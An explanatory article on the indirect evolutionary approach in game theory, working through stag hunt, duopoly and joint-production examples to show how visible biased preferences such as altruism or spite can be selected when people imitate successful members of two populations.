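# The indirect evolutionary approach: how preferences evolve when successful mutants are imitated in two-population games

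## What is the indirect evolutionary approach?

The indirect evolutionary approach is a method in game theory for working out which preferences survive in a population over the long run. When two people interact, each acts on their own preferences, which may be for money, fairness, revenge or even the other person's ruin. Their actions determine what each of them earns, called the material payoff (or fitness), and the preferences of people who earn more become more common. A taste for revenge therefore spreads if vengeful people earn more than others, regardless of how much satisfaction they take in revenge.

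Alger and Weibull (2018) explain in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* that the theory applies to traits passed on through genes or culture, so preferences can pass to children or to followers. They add that economists seldom model the transmission itself. In the cultural version, a newcomer to a population picks an established member as a mentor and adopts that person's preferences. Members with higher material payoffs attract more newcomers.

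### Games, equilibria and stable strategies

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of actions. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, introduces the subject with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Either hunter can catch a hare alone, for a payoff of 1. Catching a stag takes both hunters, and one who tries it alone gets 0. Alger requires only that a shared stag be worth more than 1 to each hunter. The table below uses a value of 2 and lists the row player's payoff first.

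| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is the action with the highest payoff against a given action of the opponent. The best reply to stag is stag (2 against 1), and the best reply to hare is hare (1 against 0). A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. In a third equilibrium, each hunter tosses a fair coin to choose between stag and hare. Both choices then earn 1 on average, because stag earns 2 half the time and hare always earns 1. Game theorists call this randomised choice a mixed strategy.

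An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates alone does worse. The Nash equilibrium in which both players hunt stag and the one in which both hunt hare are strict. The coin-tossing equilibrium is not, because a hunter who always hunts stag instead of tossing the coin loses nothing.

An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other outcome gives one player more and neither player less. The outcome in which both hunters hunt stag is efficient. A strict equilibrium can be inefficient, as when both hunt hare. They would double their payoffs if they switched to stag together, but neither can achieve this by switching alone.

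John Maynard Smith and George Price supplied the evolutionary counterpart to these ideas in 1973. Take one large population whose members meet at random in pairs, each of them born with a strategy and unable to choose another. A strategy *x* is evolutionarily stable if, whatever other strategy *y* enters the population, the *x*-players earn more on average than the *y*-players so long as the *y*-players are few enough. Write *w(x, y)* for the payoff to *x* against *y*, and *ε* for the share of entrants. An *x*-player then earns, on average,

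ε·w(x, y) + (1 − ε)·w(x, x),

while the average for a *y*-player is

ε·w(y, y) + (1 − ε)·w(y, x),

and the first of these sums must be the larger for every sufficiently small *ε*. Almost all the weight falls on encounters with *x*, so *x* must do at least as well against itself as *y* does against it. Only if those two payoffs tie do the rare encounters with *y* settle the question.

In a population of hare hunters, a share *ε* of born stag hunters earns 2*ε* on average, while everyone else earns 1. The stag hunters die out if their share starts below one half, so hunting hare is an evolutionarily stable strategy. A similar calculation shows that hunting stag is also stable. Tossing a coin to choose between the two is not stable, because born stag hunters earn 1 against coin-tossers, the same as coin-tossers earn against each other, but earn 2 against a stag hunter, where a coin-tosser earns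 1.5.

### Inherited strategies and inherited preferences

Maynard Smith and Price's model belongs to the direct approach, in which individuals inherit a strategy and selection acts on strategies. This approach leaves little room for motives other than material self-interest. An evolutionarily stable strategy is always a best reply to itself in material terms, so, as Alger and Weibull observe, nobody could tell from behaviour alone whether people had inherited the strategy or were calculating their own material advantage. Alger adds that people would have to inherit a ready-made strategy for each of the many kinds of interaction in a human life, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary belief that people understand their situation and choose what to do.

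In the indirect evolutionary approach, individuals inherit a type, usually a subjective utility function, and then choose their own actions. Let *π(a, b)* be the material payoff from taking action *a* against action *b*, and *u(a, b)* the subjective utility of the same outcome. The function *u* can take any form. Someone for whom *u* equals *π* has materialist preferences, but the theory gives materialists no initial advantage over the many other types that might be present.

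Each person's type determines what they are trying to achieve. When people meet, they play a Nash equilibrium with respect to their subjective utilities, which may not be an equilibrium with respect to material payoffs. The material payoffs from their actions, averaged over all of a type's encounters, determine whether that type's share of the population grows or shrinks. Selection then repeats these steps with the new shares.

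The stag hunt shows the difference this makes. Suppose that everyone is a materialist and the population has settled on hunting hare. Then a mutant appears, an individual of a new and initially rare type, who gets a utility of 1 from hunting stag and 0 from hunting hare, whatever the catch. If others can recognise this type, a materialist who meets the mutant expects it to hunt stag and does the same, since that earns 2 rather than 1. The mutant also earns 2. The materialists, who are the incumbents, still earn 1 when they meet each other, so the mutant's type spreads.

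In the direct approach, a mutant born to hunt stag takes the same action as one who loves stag, but it earns next to nothing because the hare hunters cannot respond to it. The mutant who loves stag also earns next to nothing if nobody can recognise its type, because the materialists go on hunting hare. It does better only when the other side sees its type and is free to adjust.

The approach assumes that people reach an equilibrium before the mix of types has changed much. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) describes preferences as fixed in the short run, while people coordinate on an equilibrium, and as evolving in the long run. In *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences Against Multiple Mutations in Multi-player Games*, Tu and Juang (2018) let behaviour adjust infinitely faster than the shares of types, an idea they credit to Reinhard Selten. *Misspecified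 learning and evolutionary stability* (2025), which applies the approach to people who draw wrong inferences about their surroundings, adopts a similar assumption from earlier work.

The assumption that behavior adjusts faster than preferences is plausible when preferences are inherited genetically, since a person can learn a game in an afternoon and gene frequencies change over generations. It is a stronger assumption when preferences spread by imitation, because a newcomer to a trade may well pick up a mentor's values about as fast as they learn how customers behave. Alger and Weibull interpret the equilibrium requirement modestly, which helps somewhat. On their reading, populations need not always be in equilibrium, but if one is, mutants should not be able to do better there than the incumbents.

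### From commitment to evolving preferences

The idea that people can profit from wanting something other than profit is older than the evolutionary models. The economist Thomas Schelling came to it as a graduate student, while reading reviews of the book that founded game theory. He recalled in 1993, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he then saw it confirmed repeatedly during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

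Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer may gain by giving up freedom of choice. In the essay's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Simply refusing to pay more won't work, because the seller knows the buyer is bluffing. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. A price of $16,001 would now cost the buyer $21,001, more than the house is worth, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller can see it. Even then, as Schelling noticed, the seller can try to get around it by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer.

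This story does not involve evolution. But the bet works by changing the buyer's incentives, and a buyer who visibly could not bear to pay more than $16,000 would not need a bet. The seller would also have no third party to buy off.

The evolutionary half of the idea came separately, from the economist Gary Becker. In 1976 he proposed that selection for genetic fitness might largely explain the preferences economists take as given, from self-interest to altruism toward kin (quoted in Collins, 2014, *Becker on evolution and economics*). Friedman, in *The Economics of Altruism*, credits Becker's model with an evolutionary explanation of altruism that extends beyond relatives.

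Two other economists, Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank, used Schelling's theory of bargaining to explain how selection could favor emotions such as anger, which can commit people to carrying out their threats. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, illustrate the argument with a house seller who flies into a rage at a low offer. If the rage is real, the seller will break off the sale even at a loss, and a buyer who sees this may pay more.

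Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, noted that a blush can betray a lie and cause great embarrassment, but that a known blusher has an advantage in dealings that depend on trust. In his model, tastes emerge according to how well they help people commit to actions that will later look unattractive. Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, distinguished steady goodwill or ill will toward particular people from passions triggered by what others do, and argued that either can lead a self-interested party to cooperate. He used King Lear's unrewarded generosity to warn that this argument has limits. He added that emotional people can survive competition with self-interested players only if they gain in material payoff, not just in their feelings.

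That condition is also the selection rule of the indirect approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari formulated in 1992. They proposed deriving preferences as the stable result of an evolutionary process instead of treating them as given, and illustrated this with a simple two-player game in which a disposition to reciprocate was stable. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) took up the harder case of people who retaliate when it is too late to prevent the damage. He argued that mutants with an incentive to retaliate reproduce more successfully, and considered both players who know each other's incentives and players who do not. The approach's name comes from a 1998 paper on trustworthiness by Güth and Hartmut Kliemt.

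### Two populations instead of one

Schelling's buyer and seller have different roles, as do most of the people in these stories. Yet most of the later literature assumes a single population and a symmetric game, in which both players have the same actions and face the same payoffs. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, obtained general results for this setting that many later papers extend.

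Part of the reason is historical, since the evolutionarily stable strategy was defined for one population and a symmetric game. It is also partly convenience. Alger acknowledges leaving out classes of individuals, such as men and women or old and young, and defends the simple model because it makes insights easy to derive. Symmetry also simplifies the question of efficiency, because if everyone uses the same strategy, there is a single highest payoff they can share. When a buyer and a seller divide a gain, however, every division that wastes nothing is Pareto efficient, so predicting efficiency is not enough to predict the price.

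Symmetric models can also include unequal roles. In 1980, Selten proposed treating an asymmetric encounter as part of a larger symmetric game in which chance first assigns the roles. Alger and Weibull give the example of ultimatum bargaining, in which a proposer offers a division of some money and a responder accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If a fair coin decides who proposes, the larger game is symmetric because each player is equally likely to get either role.

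Selten's device suits people who switch roles better than people whose roles are lasting. Under the device, a person's type governs conduct in both roles and selection acts on the average payoff, so a disposition that lowers a person's payoff as a responder can make up the loss when the same person proposes. Someone who is always a responder cannot make up the loss this way.

Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, give each role its own population, such as buyers and sellers, employers and employees, or parents and children. Individuals are matched at random, one from each population. They know their own roles, and the two sides may have different actions and material payoffs. For instance, a seller names a price, and a buyer accepts it or walks away. Both populations are large enough that mutants can make up an arbitrarily small share. Encounters repeat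 endlessly and independently, which makes it plausible that nobody chooses an action to influence how opponents behave later.

Suppose that people can see each other's types. If a member of population 1 with type *s* meets a member of population 2 with type *t*, let *a₁(s, t)* and *a₂(s, t)* be the actions they take in equilibrium. Let *μ₂(t)* be the share of type *t* in population 2. The average material payoff of type *s* is then

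F₁(s) = Σₜ μ₂(t) · π₁(a₁(s, t), a₂(s, t)).

The sum runs only over the types in the other population, since individuals are matched across populations, as when buyers meet sellers. But *F₁(s)* has to exceed the payoff of the other types in population 1, because a buyer competes with other buyers.

In a two-population version of the stag hunt, the row players are beaters, who drive the game out of the wood, and the column players are archers. At first everyone is a materialist and hunts hare. Then a share *ε* of the beaters acquires a visible love of stag. Those beaters earn 2 while the others earn 1, so the new type spreads among the beaters. The archers also gain, since each meets a stag-loving beater with probability *ε* and earns 1 + *ε* on average. But they all gain equally, so there is no selection among them. It would make no difference if archers as a group earned ten times as much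 as beaters, because new beaters imitate only other beaters.

A mutant in this setting also never meets another mutant from its own population. In a single population such meetings do occur, and though rare, they can decide whether a strategy is stable. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other, and each wants to hold course only if the other swerves. A single population in which everyone swerves with the right probability is evolutionarily stable, because mutants who do as well as incumbents against incumbents do worse than incumbents against other mutants. If the drivers instead come from two populations and mutants enter one of them, those mutants meet only incumbents of the other population. They then do as well as the incumbents in their own population, so selection doesn't remove them.

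Tu and Juang recall two ways of extending evolutionary stability to several populations when strategies are inherited. Peter Taylor's, from 1979, adds up payoffs over all the roles. Ross Cressman's, from 1992, requires only that entrants earn less than the incumbents in at least one population. When nobody meets members of their own population, a combination of strategies is evolutionarily stable under either definition exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium. Cressman's criterion is still used for inherited strategies, for example in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026), where offerers and accepters form separate groups with separate payoff tables.

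Tu and Juang find that the two criteria no longer agree when preferences are inherited and people can see one another's types. The results then also depend on the number of populations. A strict Nash equilibrium is no longer guaranteed to be stable, as the example of the archers and beaters hunting hare showed.

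## How can preferences that misstate your payoff earn you more?

Someone who maximises anything other than material payoff will sometimes choose an action that lowers that payoff. The beater who loved stag still came out ahead, because the archer could see what the beater wanted and changed plans. This is the commitment effect, in which a visible preference changes what the opponent does. The player can gain more from that change than they lose through the mistakes the preference causes.

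In the stag hunt, the beater who loves stag makes no mistake, because a materialist beater would also hunt stag once the archer does. Biased preferences usually do lead to mistakes. In a duopoly, a market with two sellers, a biased seller can choose badly and still earn more than a materialist would.

### A market with two sellers

In each of many towns, one local miller and one importer sell flour, which costs them nothing. Each decides how much to bring to market, and the price is 12 minus the total they bring. If the importer brings *x* and the miller brings *y*, the importer earns *x*(12 − *x* − *y*) and the miller earns *y*(12 − *x* − *y*). A materialist importer's best reply to *y* is (12 − *y*)/2, and a materialist miller's best reply to *x* is (12 − *x*)/2. When both are materialists, each brings 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

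Now suppose that one importer enjoys selling for its own sake, so that every unit sold feels worth *t* more than its price. This importer maximises *x*(12 − *x* − *y* + *t*) but still earns only *x* times the price. The best reply rises to (12 + *t* − *y*)/2. If the miller is a materialist who can see *t*, the two best replies meet at

x = 4 + 2t/3,  y = 4 − t/3,  price = 4 − t/3.

With *t* = 3, the importer brings 6 units and the miller brings 3. The price is 3, so the importer earns 18 and the miller 9. The importer is overproducing, since the best reply to 3 units is 4.5, which would earn 20.25. But a materialist importer never faces 3 units, because a miller who sees a materialist brings 4.

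The biased importer therefore earns 18 while other importers earn 16, so new importers copy the biased one. Millers who meet this type lose 7 each, but all millers run the same risk of meeting it, as the archers did, so there is no selection among them yet.

No visible preference could earn the importer more than 18 against a materialist miller. Whatever the importer's reason for bringing *x*, the miller replies with (12 − *x*)/2, which leaves the importer *x*(12 − *x*)/2, and this is highest at *x* = 6. The outcome is the same as if the importer had moved first. A stronger taste for selling makes the importer bring too much. With *t* = 6 the importer brings 8 and earns 16, the same as a materialist, and with any higher *t* the importer earns less than that.

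All of this depends on the miller seeing the importer's type. If types are hidden and biased importers are rare, millers expect a materialist and bring 4. An importer with *t* = 3 still overproduces, bringing 5.5, but the miller doesn't bring less in response. The price therefore falls to 2.50, and the importer earns 13.75 instead of 16.

Millers can acquire the same taste. If the miller has bias *s* and the importer has bias *t*, the importer brings 4 + (2*t* − *s*)/3, the price is 4 − (*t* + *s*)/3, and the importer earns most with a bias of 3 − *s*/4. The miller's best bias follows the same formula, with the importer's bias in place of *s*. Once all importers have a bias of 3, the best bias for a miller is 2.25. The best bias for an importer is then about 2.44, and repeating these steps brings both biases toward 2.4, where each is the best reply to the other. The table compares earnings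 when both sides have a bias of 2.4 and when neither has a bias, listing the importer's earnings first.

| | Unbiased miller | Miller with bias 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Unbiased importer** | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| **Importer with bias 2.4** | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

The importer earns more with the bias than without it, whether or not the miller is biased, and the same holds for the miller. But when both are biased, each brings 4.8 and earns 11.52, less than the 16 each would earn if both were materialists. Their customers gain because the price drops from 4 to 2.40.

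Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2005), in *The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences*, solve a general version of this market. A seller's payoff is (*α* − *b*·*y* − *x*)*x*, where *α* measures demand and *b* measures how much the other seller's output lowers one's own price. Selection settles on a bias of *b*²*α*/(4 + 2*b* − *b*²). They assume that *b* lies strictly between −1 and 1, but the formula also works for identical goods, and *α* = 12 with *b* = 1 gives 2.4 again. They interpret *t* as overconfidence about demand, which is a mistaken belief rather than a taste but leads to the same behaviour. They also explain why moderate optimists displace extreme ones. Both gain when the rival produces less, but the extreme optimist loses more by failing to play a best reply.

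### Deliberate commitment

Business owners can produce the same bias on purpose. Alger and Weibull describe a 1987 model by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in which two owners each hire a manager and choose how much the manager's bonus depends on profit and how much on sales revenue. The managers see each other's contracts and then set output. If the price is 18 minus total output and each unit costs 6 to make, profits are the same as in the flour market. Each owner's best contract, given the other's, then puts a weight of 0.6 on profit and 0.4 on revenue. A manager on that contract behaves exactly like a seller with *t* = 2.4.

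Delegation and indirect evolution share the same mathematics but offer different explanations. An owner who writes such a contract has to understand the game and foresee the rival's response. Güth and Peleg (2001), in *When will payoff maximization survive?*, point out that in indirect evolution nobody needs to be aware of the forces at work. An importer who loves selling need not know that this is profitable. Delegation also requires two people, one with the material interest and one with the distorted goal, whereas evolution can put both in the same person.

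### Why a small bias costs almost nothing

The flour market is one example, with convenient numbers. The reason behind it is more general and takes only a line of calculus. Let *x*(*t*) and *y*(*t*) be the equilibrium actions when player 1 has bias *t* and player 2 is a materialist, and let *F*(*t*) = *π₁*(*x*(*t*), *y*(*t*)) be player 1's material payoff. A small change in *t* alters *F* at the rate

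F′(t) = (∂π₁/∂x)·x′(t) + (∂π₁/∂y)·y′(t).

The first term is the direct effect, through player 1's own action. The second is the indirect effect, through the opponent's. At *t* = 0 player 1 is a materialist playing a best reply, so *π₁* is at its peak with respect to *x*. A smooth curve is flat at its peak, which makes ∂*π₁*/∂*x* zero, and the direct effect vanishes. What remains is

F′(0) = (∂π₁/∂y)·y′(0),

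the effect of the opponent's action on one's payoff times the opponent's response to the bias.

In the flour market, one more unit from the miller lowers the price by 1 on each of the importer's 4 units, so the first factor is −4. The miller withdraws a third of a unit for each unit of bias, so the second is −1/3. Their product is 4/3, so the importer gains. For example, an importer with *t* = 0.3 brings 4.2 units. This would cost the importer 0.04 if the miller still brought 4, but the miller's cut to 3.9 adds 0.42, more than ten times as much.

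If the product is negative, a small bias in the opposite direction raises your payoff. There is no first-order gain in either direction only if the product is exactly zero. Güth and Peleg use this to show that payoff maximisation can survive in symmetric games with visible types only if the opponent's action has no effect on your payoff, at least near equilibrium, or the opponent does not respond to your type.

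Güth and Peleg's first condition bears on an old defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 argued that more profitable rivals would drive out any firm that did otherwise. The argument holds in a market with so many sellers that no single rival's output matters, and Güth and Peleg give competitive markets as an example of their condition. It fails when there are two sellers who can observe each other's preferences, because the more profitable one may be the one who isn't maximising profit.

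### When selection favours altruism and when it favours spite

Most of the early work dealt with feelings about the other person rather than a taste for selling. Whether goodwill or ill will earns a player more depends on how each side responds to the other's actions. Actions are strategic complements if, when one player does more, the other's best reply is to do more as well. They are strategic substitutes, like the flour sellers' outputs, if the other's best reply is to do less.

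*Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (Bester and Güth, 1994; published in a journal in 1998) showed that altruism can be stable when actions are complements. In its model, a player who takes action *x* against *y* gets a material payoff of *x*(*m* + *k*·*y* − *x*), with *k* between −1 and 1. When *k* is positive, actions are complements and each player's action also benefits the other. The formula can describe joint production, in which each person's effort makes the other more productive and *x*² is the cost of effort.

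A glassblower and an engraver share a workshop, with *m* = 33 and *k* = 1/2. If both are materialists, each puts in an effort of 22 and earns 484. If the glassblower is instead a visible altruist, who maximises their own payoff plus a third of the engraver's, the glassblower puts in 24, more than is materially sensible, and the engraver responds by raising effort to 22.5. The engraver then earns 506.25 and the glassblower 486.

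So the altruist earns less than the partner but more than a materialist in the same position. 鵜野 points out in *選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, a Japanese-language review of Bester and Güth's paper, that the usual case against altruism misses this. An altruist always does worse than a more selfish partner, but selection compares glassblowers with other glassblowers, not with their partners.

Once both populations are altruistic to this degree, each partner puts in 24.75 and earns about 510.5. A materialist who enters either population now earns 506.25, so materialists cannot spread again. One third is the stable degree of altruism for this workshop. In Bester and Güth's formula, the stable weights are 1 − *k*/2 on one's own payoff and *k*/2 on the other's, here three quarters and one quarter. The partners would do best at an effort of 33 each, which would earn them 544.5, but selection leaves effort well below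 that level.

Alger and Weibull stress that a rare altruist succeeds here by changing what materialists do, not by exchanging help with other altruists, whom it almost never meets in a large, well-mixed population.

The same formula describes two firms that set prices for similar goods, with *x* and *y* as the prices. An altruistic firm charges more than the price that would maximize its own profit given its rival's price. The rival then raises its price too, and both firms earn more at their customers' expense. Altruism in this literature means concern for the other player in the game, and it can harm people outside the game.

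With substitutes, altruism lowers the importer's earnings and spite raises them. An importer who cares a third as much about the miller's earnings as about their own brings 3 units of flour. The miller raises output to 4.5 and earns 20.25, while the importer earns 13.50, less than the 16 a materialist would earn. A spiteful importer, who values their own earnings minus a third of the miller's, brings 4.8 units. The miller cuts output to 3.6, and the importer earns 17.28.

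Bester and Güth did not find this second result because they restricted the weight on one's own payoff to between one half and one, which rules out spite. Within that range, the stable outcome for substitutes is pure self-interest. Bolle (2000, *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*) and Alex Possajennikov (2000) pointed out that self-interest was stable only because the model excluded spite. When Possajennikov removed the restriction, he found that spite was stable.

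In all these cases, Heifetz and his co-authors show that the direction of the favoured bias depends on the product of three signs: whether the opponent's action helps or harms you, whether actions are complements or substitutes, and whether the bias makes you do more or less. An altruist does more when actions help the other player and less when they harm. In a symmetric game, the first and third signs therefore always agree for altruism and cancel out, so only whether actions are complements or substitutes matters. With a simple taste for doing more, the first and third signs can differ, so they need not cancel.

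| Situation | Effect of the other's action on you | Actions are | A taste for doing more | Favoured feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers choosing quantities | Harmful | Substitutes | Pays | Spite |
| Partners whose efforts reinforce each other | Helpful | Complements | Pays | Altruism |
| Neighbours paying for a shared drain | Helpful | Substitutes | Costs | Spite |
| Rivals who arm because the other arms | Harmful | Complements | Costs | Altruism |

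This logic can be unpleasant. In the example of the neighbours, a household that visibly does not mind if next door floods will contribute less to the drain, and the other household will make up part of the difference.

Alger and Weibull suggest that such differences might have shaped people in the past. Hunting big game takes teamwork, in which efforts are complements, whereas gatherers who compete for scarce food leave less for each other. Selection could therefore sustain more altruism in a community that lived by hunting. This conjecture assumes that a community depends mainly on one kind of interaction. People who both hunted and gathered would need either altruism that varied with the task or a single compromise level.

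The gains can also be very small. The first altruistic glassblower earns 486 against 484, less than half a percent more, so even a slight cost of having the preference would wipe out the advantage. Güth and Peleg think emotions probably do have a material cost. Anger, for instance, produces adrenaline, which they say shortens life. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* revisits the altruism and spite results with a cost attached to complex preferences. In the flour market, the best bias raises earnings by an eighth, so it could survive a larger cost.

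### Does some distortion pay in almost every game?

These early models invite the suspicion that their authors chose the preference to suit the game. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, set out to answer it by letting both vary. Their players maximise

U(x, y, t) = π(x, y) + B(x, y, t),

where *B* is any smooth distortion that disappears at *t* = 0. Altruism and spite form one such family, with *B* equal to *t* times the other player's payoff. Concern for social status forms another. The game need not be symmetric, and the players come from two large populations that initially contain every degree of the bias. Types with higher material payoffs grow faster, which Heifetz and colleagues say may happen because people imitate the decision rules of the successful.

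Their theorem has two parts, both true for almost every combination of game and family of distortions. First, a player with some non-zero degree of the distortion earns more against an unbiased opponent than a player with none. Second, the two populations never converge to a state in which everyone is a materialist.

The first part follows from the derivation above. Unless (∂*π₁*/∂*y*)·*y*′(0) is exactly zero, a small bias in one direction or the other raises the player's true payoff. If it is zero, almost any slight change to the payoffs or to the distortion makes it non-zero. "Almost every" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, like a single point on a dartboard. The second part follows from the first. If nearly everyone in population 2 were unbiased, some slightly biased type in population 1 would out-earn the unbiased type and grow at its expense, so population 1 could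 not be settling on zero bias.

The result depends on several assumptions. Players see each other's types, though Heifetz and colleagues show that in a version of the duopoly some bias survives even if players see types with a limited error. Actions vary continuously and payoffs are smooth. The equilibrium is in pure strategies (nobody randomises) and lies in the interior of the range of actions, so each player could do slightly more or slightly less. The interior condition matters because a seller already producing at full capacity does not respond to a slight extra taste for selling.

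The theorem therefore does not cover games with only a few actions, such as the stag hunt. When everyone hunts hare, a beater who gets a small extra pleasure from stag still prefers hare if the archer hunts hare, so neither need change what they hunt. The pleasure has to exceed 1, the value of a hare, before the beater will hunt stag whatever the archer does and the archer will follow. The commitment effect still exists in such games, but it requires a large bias. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses the same effect to explain cooperation in two-player, two-action games, again assuming that each player knows how altruistic the other is.

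The theorem also does not identify what replaces materialism. Heifetz and colleagues prove only that selection moves the population away from pure materialism. Alger and Weibull's summary goes beyond this by adding that some non-zero intensity of the distortion will be stable. To show where the population ends up, Heifetz and colleagues need further assumptions in their 2005 paper, including a unique equilibrium for every pair of types.

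Even then, the stable outcome depends on which preferences the model allows, because preferences in each population can be distorted in only one way, measured by a single number. In the flour market, if people can differ only in their taste for selling, each person brings 4.8 units and earns 11.52 in the stable outcome. If they can differ only in altruism or spite, the stable level of spite is one third, and each person brings 4.5 units and earns 13.50. The material payoffs are the same in both cases, and both predictions change again if mutants can have any preference.

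## How does copying successful people select preferences?

An importer with a visible taste for selling earns more than other importers, but the taste spreads only if others acquire it. In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, Heller and Winter (2020) suppose that newcomers slowly join each population and copy the types of mentors, who are more often its fitter members.

The types in Heller and Winter's paper are rules for forming beliefs about the opponent, not utility functions, but the copying works the same way for both. Heller and Winter leave open exactly how much a higher fitness helps a type spread. The simplest assumption is proportionality, so that someone who earns twice as much attracts twice as many newcomers.

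### From mentors to an equation

Suppose that a fraction *d* of a population leaves each year, regardless of type, and newcomers take the vacant places. Let *q* be the share of one type, *f* its fitness and *F* the average fitness in its population. Members of this type attract newcomers at *f*/*F* times the average rate, so a share *q·f*/*F* of the newcomers adopt it. The type's share next year is

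(1 − d)·q + d·q·f/F,

which means that it changes by

d·q·(f − F)/F.

The type grows if it earns more than its population's average and shrinks if it earns less. When there is only one other type, with fitness *g*, the change equals *d·q*(1 − *q*)(*f* − *g*)/*F*. The change is small when *q* is near 0, because few members can pass the type on, and when *q* is near 1, because few people are left to replace.

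This is a version of the replicator dynamics, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. In their equation, a type's growth rate is *f* − *F*. Dividing by *F* changes only the speed of evolution when there is one population, but with two it also changes their relative speeds, which can affect whether they settle into a stable state.

For two populations, let *q₁(s)* be the share of type *s* in population 1 and *q₂(t)* the share of type *t* in population 2. The pair of equations is

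Δq₁(s) = d·q₁(s)·(f₁(s) − F₁)/F₁,

Δq₂(t) = d·q₂(t)·(f₂(t) − F₂)/F₂.

The two equations are coupled because *f₁(s)* depends on the mix of types in population 2, and *f₂(t)* depends on the mix in population 1.

The flour market shows the coupling at work. Allow two types on each side, materialists and sellers with a bias of 2.4, and let *p* and *q* be the shares of biased importers and biased millers. A biased importer earns 1.92 more than a materialist importer against a materialist miller, and 1.28 more against a biased one. The equations become

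Δp = d·p(1 − p)(1.92 − 0.64q)/F₁,

Δq = d·q(1 − q)(1.92 − 0.64p)/F₂.

Both advantages shrink as the other side becomes biased, but they stay positive, so the bias takes over both populations. Everyone ends up poorer, even though newcomers always copy people who are doing better than their colleagues.

Preferences spread slowly this way. If 5 percent of each population is biased at first and a tenth of each population leaves every year, the bias takes about 250 years to spread to half. The altruistic glassblower's advantage is much smaller, so with the same turnover altruism would take roughly 7,000 years to spread from 5 percent of glassblowers to half. Preferences would spread faster if the imitation rule responded more sharply to success. Still, these figures make it doubtful that small advantages explain much about preferences in markets that are only a few generations old.

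The equations also leave out chance. *Population games and deterministic evolutionary dynamics* sets out the theorem that justifies this. In a large enough population, individual accidents average out, so the actual shares stay close to the equation's path for any fixed length of time. Accidents don't average out for a lone mutant, however. If importers leave one at a time and at random, and a single biased importer earns 12 percent more than the others, the biased type will still die out by chance about 89 percent of the time. Imitation can't bring back a type that has disappeared, so new types have to come from another source. Heller and Winter suggest random error or experimentation.

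### Mutants who start ahead

In the paper's online appendix, Heller and Winter (2019) apply the mentor rule to an input game, in which two partners each choose an effort between 0 and 1. A partner who exerts *x* while the other exerts *y* receives

π = x·y − x²/(2r),

where a lower *r* means that effort costs more. Take *r* = 0.8. The best reply to *y* is then 0.8*y*, so each materialist wants to do a fifth less than the other. The only equilibrium between two materialists is for both to do nothing and earn nothing.

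The incumbents in both populations overestimate their partners. When the partner exerts *y*, an incumbent believes the effort to be

ψ(y) = y/0.8 if y < 0.8, and ψ(y) = 1 if y ≥ 0.8.

An incumbent whose partner exerts 0.8 therefore believes that the partner is exerting 1, and the best reply to 1 is 0.8. The partner makes the same mistake, so both exert 0.8 and each earns 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.8²/1.6 = 0.24. For partner efforts up to 0.8, the exaggeration exactly cancels the incumbent's wish to exert a fifth less than the partner, so the incumbent matches the partner's effort.

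Now a few mutants with accurate beliefs enter population 1. Their partners at first treat them like everyone else and exert an effort of 0.8. The mutants learn to play the best reply, 0.64, and earn 0.64 × 0.8 − 0.64²/1.6 = 0.256, which is more than the incumbents' 0.24. But the partners earn only 0.112 from these encounters, and they learn to match the mutants' 0.64. The mutants then cut their effort again.

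| Stage | Mutant's effort | Partner's effort | Mutant's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants have learned, partners have not | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.256 |
| Partners adapt | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.154 |
| Mutants adapt | 0.512 | 0.64 | 0.164 |
| Partners adapt | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.098 |
| Mutants adapt | 0.41 | 0.512 | 0.105 |
| After many more rounds | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

Newcomers start choosing mentors only after this unravelling. Suppose that 5 percent of population 1 are mutants, and add 1 to every payoff to stand for income from outside the game. Mutants then have a fitness of 1 and incumbents 1.24, so a newcomer picks a mutant as mentor with probability

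0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1.24) ≈ 0.041.

If a tenth of the population leaves, the mutants' share falls from 5 to about 4.9 percent, and it keeps falling in later years. The size of the outside income affects how fast the share falls. No newcomer would choose a mutant if there were no outside income, but if 10 were added instead of 1, the probability of choosing a mutant would be 4.9 percent, just below their 5 percent share.

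The mutants fail only because copying is slower than learning. If the newcomers had arrived while the partners were still exerting 0.8, they would have picked mutants to copy slightly more than 5 percent of the time, and accurate beliefs would have spread.

The mutants are 0.016 ahead of the incumbents before their partners adapt and 0.24 behind once effort has collapsed. Leaving aside the stages in between, they come out ahead only if more than fifteen sixteenths of the encounters on their record happened before the partners adapted. Copying therefore does not have to be far slower than the partners' adaptation to select against the mutants.

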